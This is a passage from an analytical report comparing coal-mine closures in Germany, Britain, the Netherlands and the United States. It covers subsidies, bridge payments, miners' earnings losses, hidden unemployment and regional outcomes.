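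The best-known scheme, the IBA Emscher Park, ran from 1989 to 1999 and spent DM5 billion (€2.6 billion), a third of it private money, on about 120 projects. It cleaned up land, built housing and turned pits and steelworks into museums and parks. The Ruhr became a more attractive place to live, but Furnaro and colleagues report that the scheme's business parks had minimal effects on employment. WRI credits the whole scheme with 5,000 jobs, which would be about €520,000 a job, though creating jobs was only one of its aims.

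### The 2007 agreement

By the end of 2006 the industry had 35,000 workers and eight mines left, as Thoben, then North Rhine-Westphalia's economics minister, told parliament. With the miners' union's backing, the federal government, the two mining states and RAG signed an agreement on 14 August 2007 to end subsidised mining. The *Gesetz zur Finanzierung der Beendigung des subventionierten Steinkohlenbergbaus zum Jahr 2018* (2007), passed that December, set the deadline at the end of 2018.

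Critics wanted mining to end in 2012. The union, the company and most Social Democrats insisted on 2018, and the federal government later told the Bundestag that the parties had chosen that date after calculating what it would take to spare workers hardship. Underground miners could leave on a bridge payment at 50, so those who were 39 or older in 2007 would qualify by the end of 2018. With a 2012 deadline, they would have had to be about 45 in 2007. Each extra year of mining let more workers reach the age limit while still employed, so in this last phase the government was easing the loss by delaying it.

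The 2018 closure date survived two threats. The law originally required parliament to review the decision later, which left some hope that mining might continue. In 2010 the European Commission proposed allowing closure aid only until October 2014. The European policy think tank cep calculated that about €2.35 billion of planned German aid would have lapsed as a result. But the date held, and Germany deleted the review clause in July 2011, according to a research note for the Bundestag. Miners then knew for certain, more than seven years ahead, when the work would end. The last mine, Prosper-Haniel in the Ruhr, closed in December 2018.

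### How RAG avoided dismissing miners

RAG shrank mostly by not replacing people who retired or left. That alone would have been too slow, since most of the remaining pits closed within a decade. Under the 2007 agreement, about 10,600 workers moved to other jobs within coal production, usually because their own pit was closing. Those who stayed gave up pay rises and shared the remaining shifts, so more people kept their jobs but each earned somewhat less. The company promised to retrain others for different energy jobs within the group, and it helped some into service work outside it.

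The bridge payment, or *Anpassungsgeld*, which the federal government introduced in 1971, helped older miners more than any other measure. Furnaro and colleagues give the age limits as 50 for underground miners and 57 for surface workers. WRI gives a minimum age of 49 and at least 20 years of service, with better terms for underground miners. The payment was tax-free and ran for up to five years. It depended on the miner's pension rights and covered only part of his old wage. If it came to less than 60% of that wage, the company had to add to it. The federal government paid two-thirds of the cost and the mining states paid the rest.

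Suppose a miner was born in March 1960 and went underground in the Ruhr at 16. When his first pit closed in the 1990s, RAG moved him to another one, a longer drive from home. In 2007, aged 47, he learned that all the mines would shut. He went without pay rises for a while and worked fewer shifts. In March 2010 he turned 50 and left on the bridge payment.

The bridge payment ended in March 2015, when he was 55 and still too young for a pension, so he moved to a second benefit, the miners' compensation payment. According to FIM-Portal's *Knappschaftsausgleichsleistung Bewilligung*, an official guide to the benefit, a miner can claim it from 55 if he has worked underground for at least 25 years. He may earn only a limited amount while receiving it, and he loses it if he goes back to mining. In March 2020, at 60, our miner began to draw the pension for long-serving underground miners. That pension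 now ordinarily starts later, but according to FIM-Portal, people born before 1964 can still take it at 60 if they have received either of the two earlier benefits. The months on the bridge payment also count towards the 25 years the pension requires.

He therefore never had to register as unemployed, but he stopped mining ten years before his pension began. He could take other work while on the bridge payment, though not with RAG or its subsidiaries, and his wages and the payment together could not exceed his old earnings. This gave him little incentive to look for a job, and the scheme must have led many miners to leave the labour force. It eased the loss of income well but was not designed to get people into new careers.

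A colleague born in 1980 was 38 when the last mine closed, too young for any of these benefits, and had to accept retraining or a job elsewhere. WRI notes that the arrangements favoured people with long, unbroken service. Even older miners depended partly on official discretion. According to a briefing for the Bundestag, the 2008 guidelines gave them no legal right to the bridge payment, and an applicant who met every condition was entitled only to a fair decision.

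In 2007 DSK, RAG's mining subsidiary, told parliament that the industry had so far shrunk without compulsory redundancies. That seems accurate for the later decades, in the sense that nobody had to leave without being offered a benefit or a job. Miners going onto the bridge payment often received formal notice, but they had agreed to it. The claim fits the early years less well. From 1966 to 1979 the federal government made one-off payments to miners who lost their jobs when pits closed or modernised, and it supported some who were unemployed. It would have had no reason to do so if every miner had moved straight into other work.

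### What it cost

Estimates of the total range from €127 billion to €331 billion, mainly because they count different things. *Hard Coal Subsidies* (Frondel, Kambeck and Schmidt, 2007) adjusts an earlier total for inflation. The highest figures come from a much broader count by Meyer, Küchle and Hölzinger, cited by Furnaro and colleagues. Furnaro and colleagues also use that study to list the aid the industry received besides sales subsidies: tax cuts, loans, guarantees, social support for miners, and exemptions from environmental and water charges.

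| Total | Period | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| €127 billion | 1949–2007 | Aid from the federal government and the two mining states | Thoben |
| €128 billion | 1958–2005 | Federal and state aid and the electricity levy, in the money of each year | Frondel and colleagues |
| Over €165 billion | Up to about 2007 | Accumulated subsidies, adjusted for inflation | Frondel and colleagues |
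| €289 billion | 1950–2008 | Direct subsidies, broadly defined | Furnaro and colleagues |
| €331 billion | 1950–2008 | Direct and indirect subsidies | Furnaro and colleagues |

The cost per job is more informative. Frondel, Kambeck and Schmidt (2006) divided each year's subsidies by the number of employees and got about €16,000 for 1980 and €60,000 for 2005. Furnaro and colleagues quote €75,000 for 2005, perhaps because their source counted more kinds of aid. Both 2005 figures are higher than a miner's average pay at the time. Most of this money covered losses on the coal, including the cost of machinery, power and pumping as well as wages, and was not extra pay for the miners.

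Federal aid per worker rose as the industry neared its end, from roughly €48,000 for 2009 to roughly €169,000 for 2017. Total aid fell from about €1.3 billion to about €970 million, but the workforce shrank faster, from 27,317 to 5,711. (The government paid each year's aid the following January, according to a paper for the Bundestag, so these sums were paid out in 2010 and 2018.) The 2017 figure includes the cost of shutting mines, and a mine needs ventilation and pumps however few people work in it.

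Estimates for the final phase differ too. When parliament debated the 2007 law, the government planned nearly €19.5 billion in sales aid for 2009–2018. Recorded federal payments in those years came to €11.9 billion, excluding North Rhine-Westphalia's share. One estimate for 2006–2018 is €38 billion. Sales aid would explain only about €26 billion of that, assuming about €2.2 billion a year for 2006–2008, as in RAG's earlier plans, and the planned €19.5 billion for 2009–2018. The rest would have to be closure costs, bridge payments and other liabilities.

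The bridge payments cost about €100 million in 2017, a tenth of what the federal government paid in sales and closure aid that year. Some costs continued after the mines closed. D-EITI's *Data on subsidies in the German hard coal industry* lists federal bridge payments up to 2024. Pumps must also run indefinitely to keep mine water out of drinking water and drain land that has sunk. A foundation that owns RAG's former chemicals business pays for this work, which cost €291 million in 2019.

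### How the miners and the region fared

Nobody seems to have compared German miners' later earnings with those of similar workers elsewhere, as Jacobson and colleagues did for Pennsylvania. The last generation fairly clearly avoided a sudden loss of income. But we don't know whether a miner who moved into another trade at 35 earned less than he would have in the pit, or for how long.

Between 1960 and 2001, the Ruhr lost 839,000 production jobs and gained 801,000 service jobs, according to WRI. But the new jobs tended to pay less, and many must have gone to people who had never worked in a pit or a steelworks. By 2014, the region had 22 universities and colleges with more than 250,000 students. Brauers and colleagues count over 300,000 jobs in the health sector and describe a technology centre in Dortmund that specialises in microsystems. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, since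 services and higher education expanded all over Germany.

WRI writes that unemployment stayed relatively low in the Ruhr, whereas Brauers and colleagues report a strong increase. The accounts could differ because they reflect different periods, the early boom years or the decades after them. In March 2006, North Rhine-Westphalia had about a million registered unemployed and 7.4 million people in work. The north of the Ruhr has had above-average unemployment, lower incomes and education levels, and high child poverty. As of 2019, the gap between it and the rest of the region was growing.

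The last miners can have had little effect on that figure of one million. Even if all of the roughly 36,000 had lost their jobs at once in 2006 and found no other work, the number of unemployed people in the state would have risen by less than 4%. The damage in a few mining towns would have been much greater. The region's larger problem was the loss of several hundred thousand coal and steel jobs in earlier decades, which a careful final phase of closures could do nothing about.

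Mining set off earth tremors in the Saar in 2008, and the region's last pit shut in 2012, six years before the Ruhr's. The Saar was a smaller field than the Ruhr, which had about three-quarters of Germany's coal workers in 2007. A Ruhr miner whose pit closed could often move to another within commuting distance. After 2012, a Saar miner too young for the bridge payment could stay in the industry only by going to a coalfield in another state.

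### Did the subsidies hold back new industry?

Oei, Brauers and Herpich (2020), in *Lessons from Germany’s hard coal mining phase-out*, conclude that a faster closure would have cost much less and "paved the way for new industries". They compare the Ruhr with the Saar using economic, social and geographical indicators, which helps identify which regional policies worked where. But both coalfields received the same national subsidies for decades, so the comparison cannot be used to determine what would have happened to either without them.

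Frondel and colleagues similarly argued, from theory, that subsidised mining tied up tens of thousands of capable workers and billions of euros that could have gone into research, education or transport. The coal association countered that mining supported about 100,000 jobs in all, and that each euro of aid produced €1.60 of economic activity. The economists replied that paying people to dig up a sound road and tar it again would also generate activity. That is a good answer to the €1.60 figure, which does not account for what else the money could have done. But it does not show that the state would have spent the money well, and the DM17 billion programme of 1968, which put so much into coal and steel, is a reason to doubt that it would have.

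The ground lock, in which coal companies kept land off the market and some employers went elsewhere, is more direct evidence. Whether subsidies caused this is less certain. Without state support, a company losing money on coal would have been under more pressure to sell its land, but it might also have left behind contaminated sites that nobody wanted.

Lusatia, in the east, is the other German coal region that might serve as a comparison. Its lignite mining collapsed within a few years of reunification in 1990. Umweltbundesamt's *Lessons learnt from structural change processes* (2022), a study for Germany's environment agency, compares Lusatia with the Ruhr and concludes that regions need forward-looking, carefully timed policies. Lusatia has struggled more than the Ruhr, but it is rural and lost most of its other industry and its whole political system at the same time as its mines, so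 its troubles are weak evidence for slow closure.

Evaluations of regional aid come closer to measuring cause and effect. Furnaro and colleagues cite a study of the national fund for economically weak regions in 2009–16, which found that the fund clearly raised employment in the firms it supported and moderately raised regional output. Most of the money went to eastern Germany, so the study is weak evidence about the Ruhr in the 1970s. It does suggest that money for new employers can create jobs, which nobody has shown for subsidies on coal sales. Furnaro and colleagues add that there is no comprehensive evaluation of Germany's policies for its coal regions.

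### Would paying the miners directly have been cheaper?

In 2007 the critics at RWI, the economic research institute in Essen where Frondel and colleagues worked, told parliament that Germany could stop mining coal in 2009 but keep the miners on the payroll, with employment still falling to zero by 2018 as planned. RWI roughly estimated that this would save up to €10 billion of the €19.5 billion in planned sales aid.

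RWI's claim is plausible for the final decade, even allowing for employers' social contributions. Annual employment from 2009 to 2018 adds up to about 144,000 worker-years, so half of the sales aid comes to about €68,000 per worker per year. That is more than the 2005 subsidy of €60,000 per job, which Frondel and colleagues described as several times a miner's average pay.

Frondel and colleagues proposed that the miners repair the damage mining had done rather than sit idle, and argued that many could find jobs elsewhere with the help of severance pay. They had a point about demand for skilled workers, but even if many had found jobs, thousands could still have been left without work, and people in their late forties would have had the most difficulty finding it.

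Schmitt, an economist in Essen, doubted that early closure would save the €12 billion estimated by the liberal Free Democrats. He pointed out that if mining shrank as planned until 2012, closing the remaining pits then would avoid subsidies on only about 40 million tonnes of coal. At roughly €100 a tonne, the figure estimated by Frondel and colleagues, the saving would be about €4 billion. He also questioned whether RAG could close its pits in an orderly way and lay off more than 30,000 workers without causing hardship. Furnaro and colleagues report a similarly wide range of savings, €4–10 billion, which includes avoided environmental damage.

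All these estimates cover only the last decade or so. Nobody has made a similar estimate for the 1970s or 1980s, when there were several times as many miners and steelmakers were also cutting jobs. Paying that many miners directly would have cost far more, and they would have found other work less easily than in 1960. The subsidy per job was also much lower in those decades, so ending it would have saved less per job.

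### The case for social peace

Defenders of the policy judge it mainly by how miners were treated. In *Social Engineering for Coal Mine Closures*, published in a mining journal, Van de Loo (2019) argues that the final closure was bearable only because it was gradual, running until the end of 2018. He credits the bridge payment, transfers within one company, and training and placement in other industries. He concedes that the main weakness was that the federal government never backed an overall plan for what would replace coal in the mining regions.

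His account of how RAG avoided mass dismissals is convincing, because the rules are consistent with the employment figures. The larger claim, that only a slow, subsidised closure could have kept the peace, depends on a comparison with other countries. In Britain, where pits closed faster, miners fought a long and bitter strike, but Britain also had different unions and a weaker safety net. RWI's plan would have kept the same jobs on the same schedule, so it might have kept the peace too, although miners might have objected to drawing wages for years from an industry that no longer produced anything.

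In their 2006 polemic, Frondel and colleagues wrote that judging the short-term effects of ending the subsidies would require full information on miners' skills and working lives. Nobody has provided that information. Without it, we can still say that Germany closed its mines without mass dismissals and that, in the last decade at least, it probably paid about twice what that required.

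## British and Dutch coal: two faster closures

Britain and the Netherlands closed their coal mines much faster than Germany did. Britain closed most of its pits in about a decade after 1985, and the Netherlands closed all of its mines in the nine years after December 1965. The British government paid miners to leave during a period of mass unemployment but did not guarantee them other work. The Dutch promised mineworkers a suitable job or a pension before dismissing them, and began the closures when employers were short of staff.

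### Britain's slow decline and fast collapse

British coal output peaked in 1913, when 1.1 million miners worked in 3,024 mines, according to *The State of the Coalfields 2024* (Fothergill, Gore and Leather, 2024). The state took over the mines in 1947, and ten years later the industry still employed about 700,000 people. By 1980 it employed 237,000 and depended on government subsidies.

For most of that period the state-owned National Coal Board could offer miners work at another pit. In the 1960s it moved men from Scotland and the north-east of England to Yorkshire and the Midlands, where it still needed them. Others left for factory jobs.

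In 1984 the National Coal Board's plan to close about 20 pits set off a year-long strike, which the miners lost. *Job displacement costs of phasing out coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2023) reports that the government began to withdraw its support in 1985 and that a third of the mines closed within two years. It also reports that only 26 mines were working when the government privatised the industry in 1994, down from more than 200 at the start of the 1980s, and that more than 200,000 miners, about 90% of the workforce, had lost their jobs since 1980.

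The slow phase removed more jobs per year than the fast one, about 20,000 a year from 1957 to 1980 compared with about 15,000 a year from 1980 to 1994. But the later losses came out of a much smaller workforce, which shrank by roughly 15% a year instead of 5%. Retirements and ordinary departures can account for most of a 5% annual reduction, but at 15% most of the people leaving are miners who would otherwise have stayed. Unemployment had also risen, from around 2% for much of the 1960s to above 11% in 1984.

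The main help for miners in the fast phase was money. From 1984 the Board offered men under 50 a lump sum of £1,000 for each year of service, and older men could draw weekly payments as well. Many miners took the offer. Some transferred to other pits instead, but this helped only until those pits also closed.

### What the miners lost

Rud and colleagues followed 2,152 miners who left their last mining job between 1979 and 1995. The miners were between 25 and 55, worked full-time, and had been with the same employer for at least two years. The data come from an annual survey of a random 1% of employees, which employers are legally required to complete from their payrolls. The survey identifies people by National Insurance number, so researchers can follow them from one employer to the next.

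Hardly any miners kept their jobs, so the researchers had to find a long-term comparison group outside mining. They matched each miner to a manual manufacturing worker with a similar occupation, age, county, working hours and past pay. Shortly before the job losses, the miners earned an average of £355 a week and the comparison group £353, in 2000 prices. Workers in the comparison group could later lose their own jobs. Including only those who kept their jobs, as Jacobson and colleagues did, would probably have made the British earnings losses look even larger.

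| Miners counted | Pay gap in first year | Pay gap after 15 years | Total loss, in years of former pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in work at the time | 40% | 20% | 3.9 |
| Those with some pay within four years | 80% | 10–20% | 4.0 |
| All, with missing pay counted as zero | 90% | 30% | 6.0 |

The totals cover fifteen years and discount later losses at 5% a year. Hourly wages fell about as much as weekly pay, so shorter hours were not the cause. Even in the last row, where many miners have no recorded pay, lower wages account for 64% of the loss. Rud and colleagues believe these are the largest losses yet estimated for displaced workers. They cite an American study that put the loss at about 1.7 years of former pay over twenty years.

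The average loss for all miners probably lies between the second and third rows. The survey leaves out self-employed people and some very low-paid jobs, so in the third row, a miner who became a self-employed taxi driver counts as earning nothing. The second row omits miners who never worked again. The estimated losses were larger when the researchers changed the comparison group or counted only underground miners.

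These figures also leave out redundancy pay and benefits. Six years of former pay was about £100,000 in 2000 prices. A miner with twenty years' service who took the 1984 terms received £20,000, or roughly £38,000 in 2000 prices. That would have covered about 40% of the six-year loss, or about 60% of the loss for a miner who found another job and stayed in work. The lump sums eased the loss considerably but did not help miners find new jobs.

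Some of the lost wages may have been compensation for dangerous work. If so, a miner who moved to a safer job lost less overall than the fall in his pay. Rud and colleagues cannot tell how much of the wage loss was due to this rather than to specialised skills, union wages or reluctance to move.

### Did the speed make it worse?

Miners who lost their jobs around the time of the 1984 strike had the largest losses. Those who left in the late 1970s and early 1980s did better, as did those who left in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when pits were still closing quickly. The earlier group's results fit the idea that fast closure is more harmful, but the later group's fit it less well, so the state of the job market in the year a miner left may have mattered as much as the pace of closure.

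Rud and colleagues also compared miners who had lost their jobs with miners who would lose theirs later. In the long run, the two groups' losses did not differ significantly. Miners whose pits stayed open a few years longer gained the wages of those years, but apparently no better prospects afterwards. This is the clearest evidence from British coal that delay alone does little to ease a job loss. This finding does not apply to miners who could have retired in the meantime, as many German miners did.

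### From the pit to incapacity benefit

Many former miners did not appear in the unemployment figures. Rud and colleagues cite research that found that only about 30% of the men who were miners in 1981 had jobs ten years later. More than half of former miners said they were permanently sick or had retired early.

Fothergill and colleagues explain how the rise in incapacity benefit claims spread to people who had never been miners. These benefits support people whose health limits their ability to work, and at first many of the extra claimants were former miners. Other ex-miners competed for the remaining local jobs, and employers tended to choose the healthier applicants. People in poorer health were left without work and claimed the benefits, and over time these claimants included more women.

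*Mining communities, unemployment and incapacity benefits*, a summary of research covering 1981 to 2004, reports that 336,000 people in the English and Welsh coalfields were claiming incapacity benefits in mid-2004, including 135,000 women. Only 67,000 were claiming unemployment benefits.

Christina Beatty and Steve Fothergill of Sheffield Hallam University call part of this group the hidden unemployed. Their 2023 paper, *The persistence of hidden unemployment among incapacity claimants in large parts of Britain*, extends the argument to the whole country. They start from the share of people who claim incapacity benefits in places close to full employment, adjust it for the poorer health of other areas, and count claims above that level as hidden unemployment.

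The hidden unemployed may have real health problems and still be able to work where jobs are plentiful. A former miner of 50 with a damaged back might find light work in a prosperous town where employers are short of staff, but give up looking in a pit village with no vacancies. This is the labour-force exit in Levy Yeyati's model of the queue for new work, except that the person who leaves need not be the one whose job disappeared. A programme for redundant miners would therefore have missed many of the people who ended up without work.

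### The coalfields today

About 5.7 million people live in the former coalfields, and nearly all the surviving miners have passed pension age. Fothergill and colleagues give these figures for people aged 16 to 64:

| Measure | Former coalfields | Great Britain | South East England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official unemployment rate, 2023 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| In work, excluding students, 2023 | 77.4% | 80.2% | 82.4% |
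| On incapacity benefits, September 2023 | 11.3% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| On any out-of-work benefit, September 2023 | 16.6% | 13.3% | 9.0% |
| Unemployment including hidden, 2022 | 7.3% | 5.8% | 3.8% |

Official unemployment in the coalfields had therefore fallen to the national average, but just over 400,000 residents were on incapacity benefits, about 110,000 more than there would have been at the national claim rate. To reach the national employment rate, another 90,000 residents would have had to find work, 10,000 more than in 2018.

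The coalfields gained 220,000 jobs between 2012 and 2022. Warehouses now employ more than 175,000 people there, almost as many as coal did just before the strike. But the coalfields still have only 57 employee jobs per 100 working-age residents, compared with 73 nationally, and full-time workers living there earn 6–7% less per hour than the national average. Many of the warehouse jobs have gone to young migrants, partly because older residents in poor health cannot do them or do not want them.

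In the South Wales coalfield, 19.2% of working-age people claim out-of-work benefits, compared with 10.4% in the small coalfield of South Derbyshire and North West Leicestershire, where residents can easily commute to nearby cities. A mining town's distance from other employers seems to have mattered a great deal.

Pit closures cannot explain all of today's gap between the coalfields and the national average. Britain's main regional cities, such as Glasgow and Liverpool, have slightly higher unemployment than the coalfields when the figures include hidden unemployment, and most of those cities lost other industries. Governments spent money on retraining, small businesses and roads in the coalfields, but Rud and colleagues judge that these programmes had limited success.

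### Why the Dutch closed their mines

The Dutch mines were all in Limburg, the country's southernmost province. They employed 55,000 people in 1958 and 45,000 in mid-1965. Coal then provided a quarter of all men's jobs in the south of the province and half of those in its eastern mining district. The largest employer was the government-owned State Mines, later known as DSM.

Coal had lost its market to cheaper fuels. Prospectors had found natural gas at Slochteren, in the northern province of Groningen, in 1959. *The Dutch Energy Transition* (van Calcar and Scholten, 2018) credits this discovery with starting the country's move away from coal. Nijsten's critical evaluation of the government's regional policy, *Evaluatie van het regionaal-economisch beleid in het herstructureringsgebied Zuid-Limburg na de mijnsluiting*, adds that Dutch coal cost more than American coal and that Dutch refineries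 produced far more oil products than the country needed. Unlike German mines, the Limburg mines had few long-term contracts with steelworks or power stations, and little subsidy.

The Dutch government could give up coal more easily because the country had its own gas to replace it. The State Mines, the main mining employer, also had a stake in gas because it owned 40% of Gasunie, the company that sold it. But the gas field was at the other end of the country and could not employ many miners.

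### No dismissal without a job or a pension

The Dutch economics minister, Joop den Uyl, announced the closures in December 1965. The first large mine to close, the Maurits, had 8,000 jobs. The government's rule was that no mine would close without enough replacement work, so it delayed the announcement until it could also promise a car factory nearby, which the manufacturer DAF expected to employ 6,000 people.

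Jochems (1971), in *Vijf jaar mijnsluiting en de gevolgen voor het personeel*, describes how the mining companies applied this rule to individuals. Jochems helped plan the reductions as a personnel official at DSM, so he knew the system well but had reason to present it favourably. The companies promised to dismiss a worker only if he had a reasonable chance of suitable work or a pension. A worker could turn down several offers. If he kept refusing, a committee of employers' and workers' representatives had to decide whether he was being unreasonable before the company could dismiss him. Jochems writes that this was rarely necessary, and that almost nobody became unemployed through dismissal.

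Staff at each mine looked for vacancies first and then for people to fill them. This let them offer employers a mixed group of a few hard-to-place workers and some younger or more skilled ones. DSM kept its mines' production plans flexible, so output could fall faster or slower depending on how many people had left. In terms of the queue model, this tied the rate of displacement to the region's adjustment capacity.

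The closures went much faster than the government had planned. It had expected about 10,000 jobs to go in three years, but 30,000 went in five, because there were more vacancies and new service jobs than anyone had foreseen. In all, 33,500 people left, and the mines hired 3,500 others to keep running until they closed.

| Destination, mid-1965 to mid-1970 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New job outside mining and DSM | 13,400 | 40% |
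| Job in DSM's chemical division | 3,500 | 10% |
| Old-age or disability pension | 5,800 | 18% |
| Bridge payment until pension | 4,800 | 14% |
| Return to home country (foreign workers) | 3,900 | 12% |
| Sheltered work for people with disabilities | 2,100 | 6% |

Only half of those who left therefore needed an ordinary new job. Underground workers normally retired at 55, and the bridge payment let them leave up to five years earlier. The foreign workers had officially resigned voluntarily, but their departure moved some of the adjustment outside the Netherlands.

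Miners who found lower-paid work received an early form of wage insurance. The scheme paid 60% of the gap between their old and new wages for one to two and a half years, depending on age and service. A miner whose weekly wage fell from 250 guilders to 200 would receive another 30. The European Coal and Steel Community and the Dutch government split the cost equally. The payments were meant to let families adjust gradually to a lower income. If Limburg miners' wages recovered as slowly as those of British miners, most of the loss came after the payments had stopped.

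About 5,000 people retrained, roughly half of those the scheme helped into new jobs. Trainers often designed the course with the future employer, and some trainees stayed on the mine's payroll until they finished. These courses were probably more useful than general ones because they led to a specific vacancy. Retraining did draw some people away from the region. More than a quarter of the supervisors and other staff who found new work took jobs outside South Limburg, compared with less than a tenth of manual workers.

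Workers over 40 who were too young for the bridge payment were the hardest to place, especially surface workers and office staff. Some former coal-face workers were unhappy in the metal factories they moved to. Nijsten cites research that found they missed the higher pay, shorter hours, independence and comradeship of the mine.

### Jobs that came late or not at all

New factories employed fewer miners than the government had hoped. Firms that received investment subsidies planned 14,894 jobs in 1966–69 but created 6,191, and former miners filled about half of those. DAF employed 2,500 people in 1969 instead of the planned 3,500. In the early years, existing vacancies, pensions and DSM's own chemical plants did more than the new factories to make the closures possible.

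Nijsten argues that the subsidies attracted the wrong firms. From the late 1960s the government paid 25% of the cost of land, buildings and machines for a new plant. Companies with strong profits could afford to stay near the big western cities, while weaker ones moved to Limburg for the subsidies and cheap labour. Apart from chemicals, most of the subsidised jobs were in shrinking industries. Nijsten infers the firms' motives mainly from where the jobs went, but the evidence on shrinking industries is solid.

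Aid to the remaining private mines may also have kept an employer out. Frans Dohmen, a former leader of the Catholic miners' union, recalled that the American company Burroughs wanted to set up in Limburg but would have needed the workers of three mines. The state was subsidising those mines, so their owners had no reason to close them. Burroughs went to Belgium, where it later employed 8,000 people. This is one man's recollection, but it resembles the German coal companies' refusal to sell land to new employers.

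The government had more control over its own offices. It moved the civil servants' pension fund, part of the national statistics office, and several tax and defence departments to the mining district, but by 1969 only the pension fund had arrived. In 1972 the government set a target of 2,000 relocated jobs, which it met at the end of 1977, three years after the last mine closed. Some staff moved with their jobs, enough to visibly increase migration to Limburg in the early 1970s. The government also promised Maastricht a medical faculty.

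### The people the guarantee left out

The guarantee covered only employees of the mining companies. Cobbenhagen and Severijns, in *Towards knowledge intensive regional economy*, count more than 44,000 mining jobs lost between 1965 and 1975 and another 30,000 in related industries, where workers had no guarantee.

The scheme gave employers financial incentives to hire former miners, and Nijsten concludes that this pushed other jobseekers aside. The regional development agency admitted that the closures had kept up their pace during the 1967 recession partly at the expense of other groups. Young people had particular trouble finding work. The share of men aged 19 to 24 among the region's registered jobless men rose from 20% in 1966 to 30% in 1976. According to ECDPM's *Limburg’s black gold, the move away from it*, youth unemployment peaked at 22%.

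In *De arbeidsmarkt in Limburg 1960*, Derks follows Limburg's labour market up to 2005. The gap between unemployment in Limburg and in the rest of the country widened until 1978. The government then created many extra jobs, often temporary ones, and the gap began to narrow. By 1990 it had closed for the province as a whole, and the government ended its programme. But in the south, where the mines had been, unemployment was again a quarter above the national rate in 2004. Employment in South Limburg did not return to its 1965 level until 1996.

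Disability claims in South Limburg followed much the same pattern as in the British coalfields. In 2002–04, men there were a third more likely to receive disability benefits than Dutch men in general, and women were a quarter more likely than Dutch women. Mining had damaged many men's health, but that cannot explain the women's claims or the high rates among people too young to have worked in the mines. Until the early 1980s, officials considered a person's chances of finding work when deciding a claim, so a shortage of jobs led directly to more disability benefits. Derks suggests that living on benefits then came to seem normal in some families, which is possible, but he does not test the idea.

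It is hard to say how much of this the closures caused. Limburg already had more disability claimants than average in 1970, the first year with figures, and women there had always been less likely to do paid work. Derks leaves open whether the setback after the mid-1990s was a late effect of the closures or a result of ending the programme in 1990.

### Separating speed from support

Limburg's closure was both fast and planned, and it suggests that speed alone does not determine how badly miners fare. Its mines lost two-thirds of their jobs in five years, a faster rate than Britain's between 1980 and 1994, yet its miners clearly did better than Britain's in the first five years. Almost none went directly from mining into unemployment, whereas British miners' average pay fell by 80–90% in the first year.

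In *Ensuring a Just Transition*, a World Bank case study, Godinho contrasts Britain's "unmanaged shock" and Germany's expensive "managed delay" with the Dutch closure, which she presents as proof that a well-planned transition need not have high costs or severe long-term effects. The first five years support her view of the planning. The later unemployment and disability figures do not fit her claim about long-term effects, and the guarantee protected the miners far better than it protected the region.

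Nobody has compared the later earnings of Limburg miners with those of similar workers, as Rud and colleagues did for Britain. A miner who left for a factory in 1967 avoided unemployment, but he may still have earned much less for the rest of his life. Comparing the miners with workers at the mines' suppliers would be more informative than comparing countries, because the suppliers' workers lost their jobs in the same region and the same years, but without the guarantee. If their earnings turned out to have fallen much further than the miners' earnings, support would be the likely reason.

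Too much else differed between the two countries to isolate the effect of policy. The Dutch had far fewer miners to find new jobs for, and their largest mining company had a growing chemical business. Most importantly, they started closing mines during a labour shortage. As the shortage eased in the 1970s, the remaining miners became harder to place and unemployment in the region rose, although the policy had if anything become more generous.

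The pace of closures under the Dutch guarantee also depended on the labour market. The mines could shed 6,000 workers a year because employers and the pension scheme could absorb that many. If Britain had adopted the same rule in 1985, when unemployment was above 11%, it would have had to keep many pits open for longer or retire far more miners early.

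## American coal: decline without a national plan

American coal mining employed about 234,000 people in 1979, 72,000 in 2000 and 51,000 in 2019, by Hanson's count. Employment fell to about 38,000 in 2021, the second year of the pandemic. The federal government never set a closing date, as Germany did, or promised miners a job or a pension, as the Dutch did. Companies decided when to close mines, and the miners they laid off relied mainly on benefits open to any American worker.

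Until 2000 the American coal workforce shrank by 5–6% a year, about as fast as Britain's did between 1957 and 1980. After a brief recovery, it fell from 91,611 in 2011 to 51,795 in 2016, or about 11% a year. The 2011 and 2016 figures come from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Supporting the Nation's Coal Workers and Communities in a Changing Energy Landscape*, a policy brief produced with the Utility Workers Union of America.

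### Machines, western coal and cheap gas

Nearly nine-tenths of the net job loss between 1979 and 2019 had happened by 2000. The brief attributes the long decline to mechanisation, which began in the 1960s, and to a shift from the 1980s towards large mines in the West. Both raised output per miner. Falling oil prices in the 1980s also reduced demand for coal.

These causes overlap too much to attribute a share of the job losses to each. Mining a ton of coal takes far more labour in Appalachia than elsewhere, so when buyers switched from Kentucky coal to Wyoming coal, jobs were lost even if the country burned as much coal as before.

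Cheap gas caused most of the second collapse. Drillers had learned to extract gas from shale by hydraulic fracturing, and power companies switched from coal to gas. Wind and solar power also became cheaper, and coal's share of American electricity fell from about 50% in 2010 to about 20% in 2020. *Transitional Costs and the Decline of Coal* (Colmer, Krause and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the falling price of gas relative to coal explains 92% of the drop in coal output between 2008 and 2016, and environmental regulation another 6%. The split may differ for jobs, because the losses were concentrated in labour-intensive Appalachia, where the best seams were also running out. But regulation could be a main cause of the job losses only if it cut jobs far more than it cut output.

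Both collapses were largely technological displacement. Machines replaced miners in the first, and in the second a new drilling method produced a cheaper rival.

### What the miners lost

Colmer and colleagues used tax and census records to follow everyone whose main earnings came from a coal-mining employer in any year from 2005 to 2021, about 218,000 people. More than half had worked mainly in coal for fewer than five of those years. The study therefore focuses on 29,500 people born between 1955 and 1985 who had worked full-time in coal every year from 2007 to 2011. They earned an average of $92,000 in 2011 (in 2019 dollars), although only 7% had a degree.

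The comparison group was 123,000 other full-time workers. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, region, earlier pay, time with the employer and workplace size.

Between 2012 and 2019, American coal workers lost an average of 1.6 years of their former pay, or about $147,000 for someone on the average wage. The average loss includes workers whose mines stayed open, so those who lost their jobs probably lost more. This is one reason the figure is not comparable with the four to six years' pay that British miners lost over fifteen years.

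The table divides the gap by where people worked. "Same area" means the commuting zone (a group of counties that share a labour market) where they lived in 2011.

| Work done in 2012–19 | Earnings gap (years of former pay) | Gap in years worked | Gap in pay per year worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same industry, same area | +0.07 | +0.64 | −13% |
| Same industry, different area | +0.02 | +0.10 | −16% |
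| Different industry, same area | −1.35 | −0.90 | −30% |
| Different industry, different area | −0.34 | −0.21 | −34% |
| All work | −1.60 | −0.37 | −17% |

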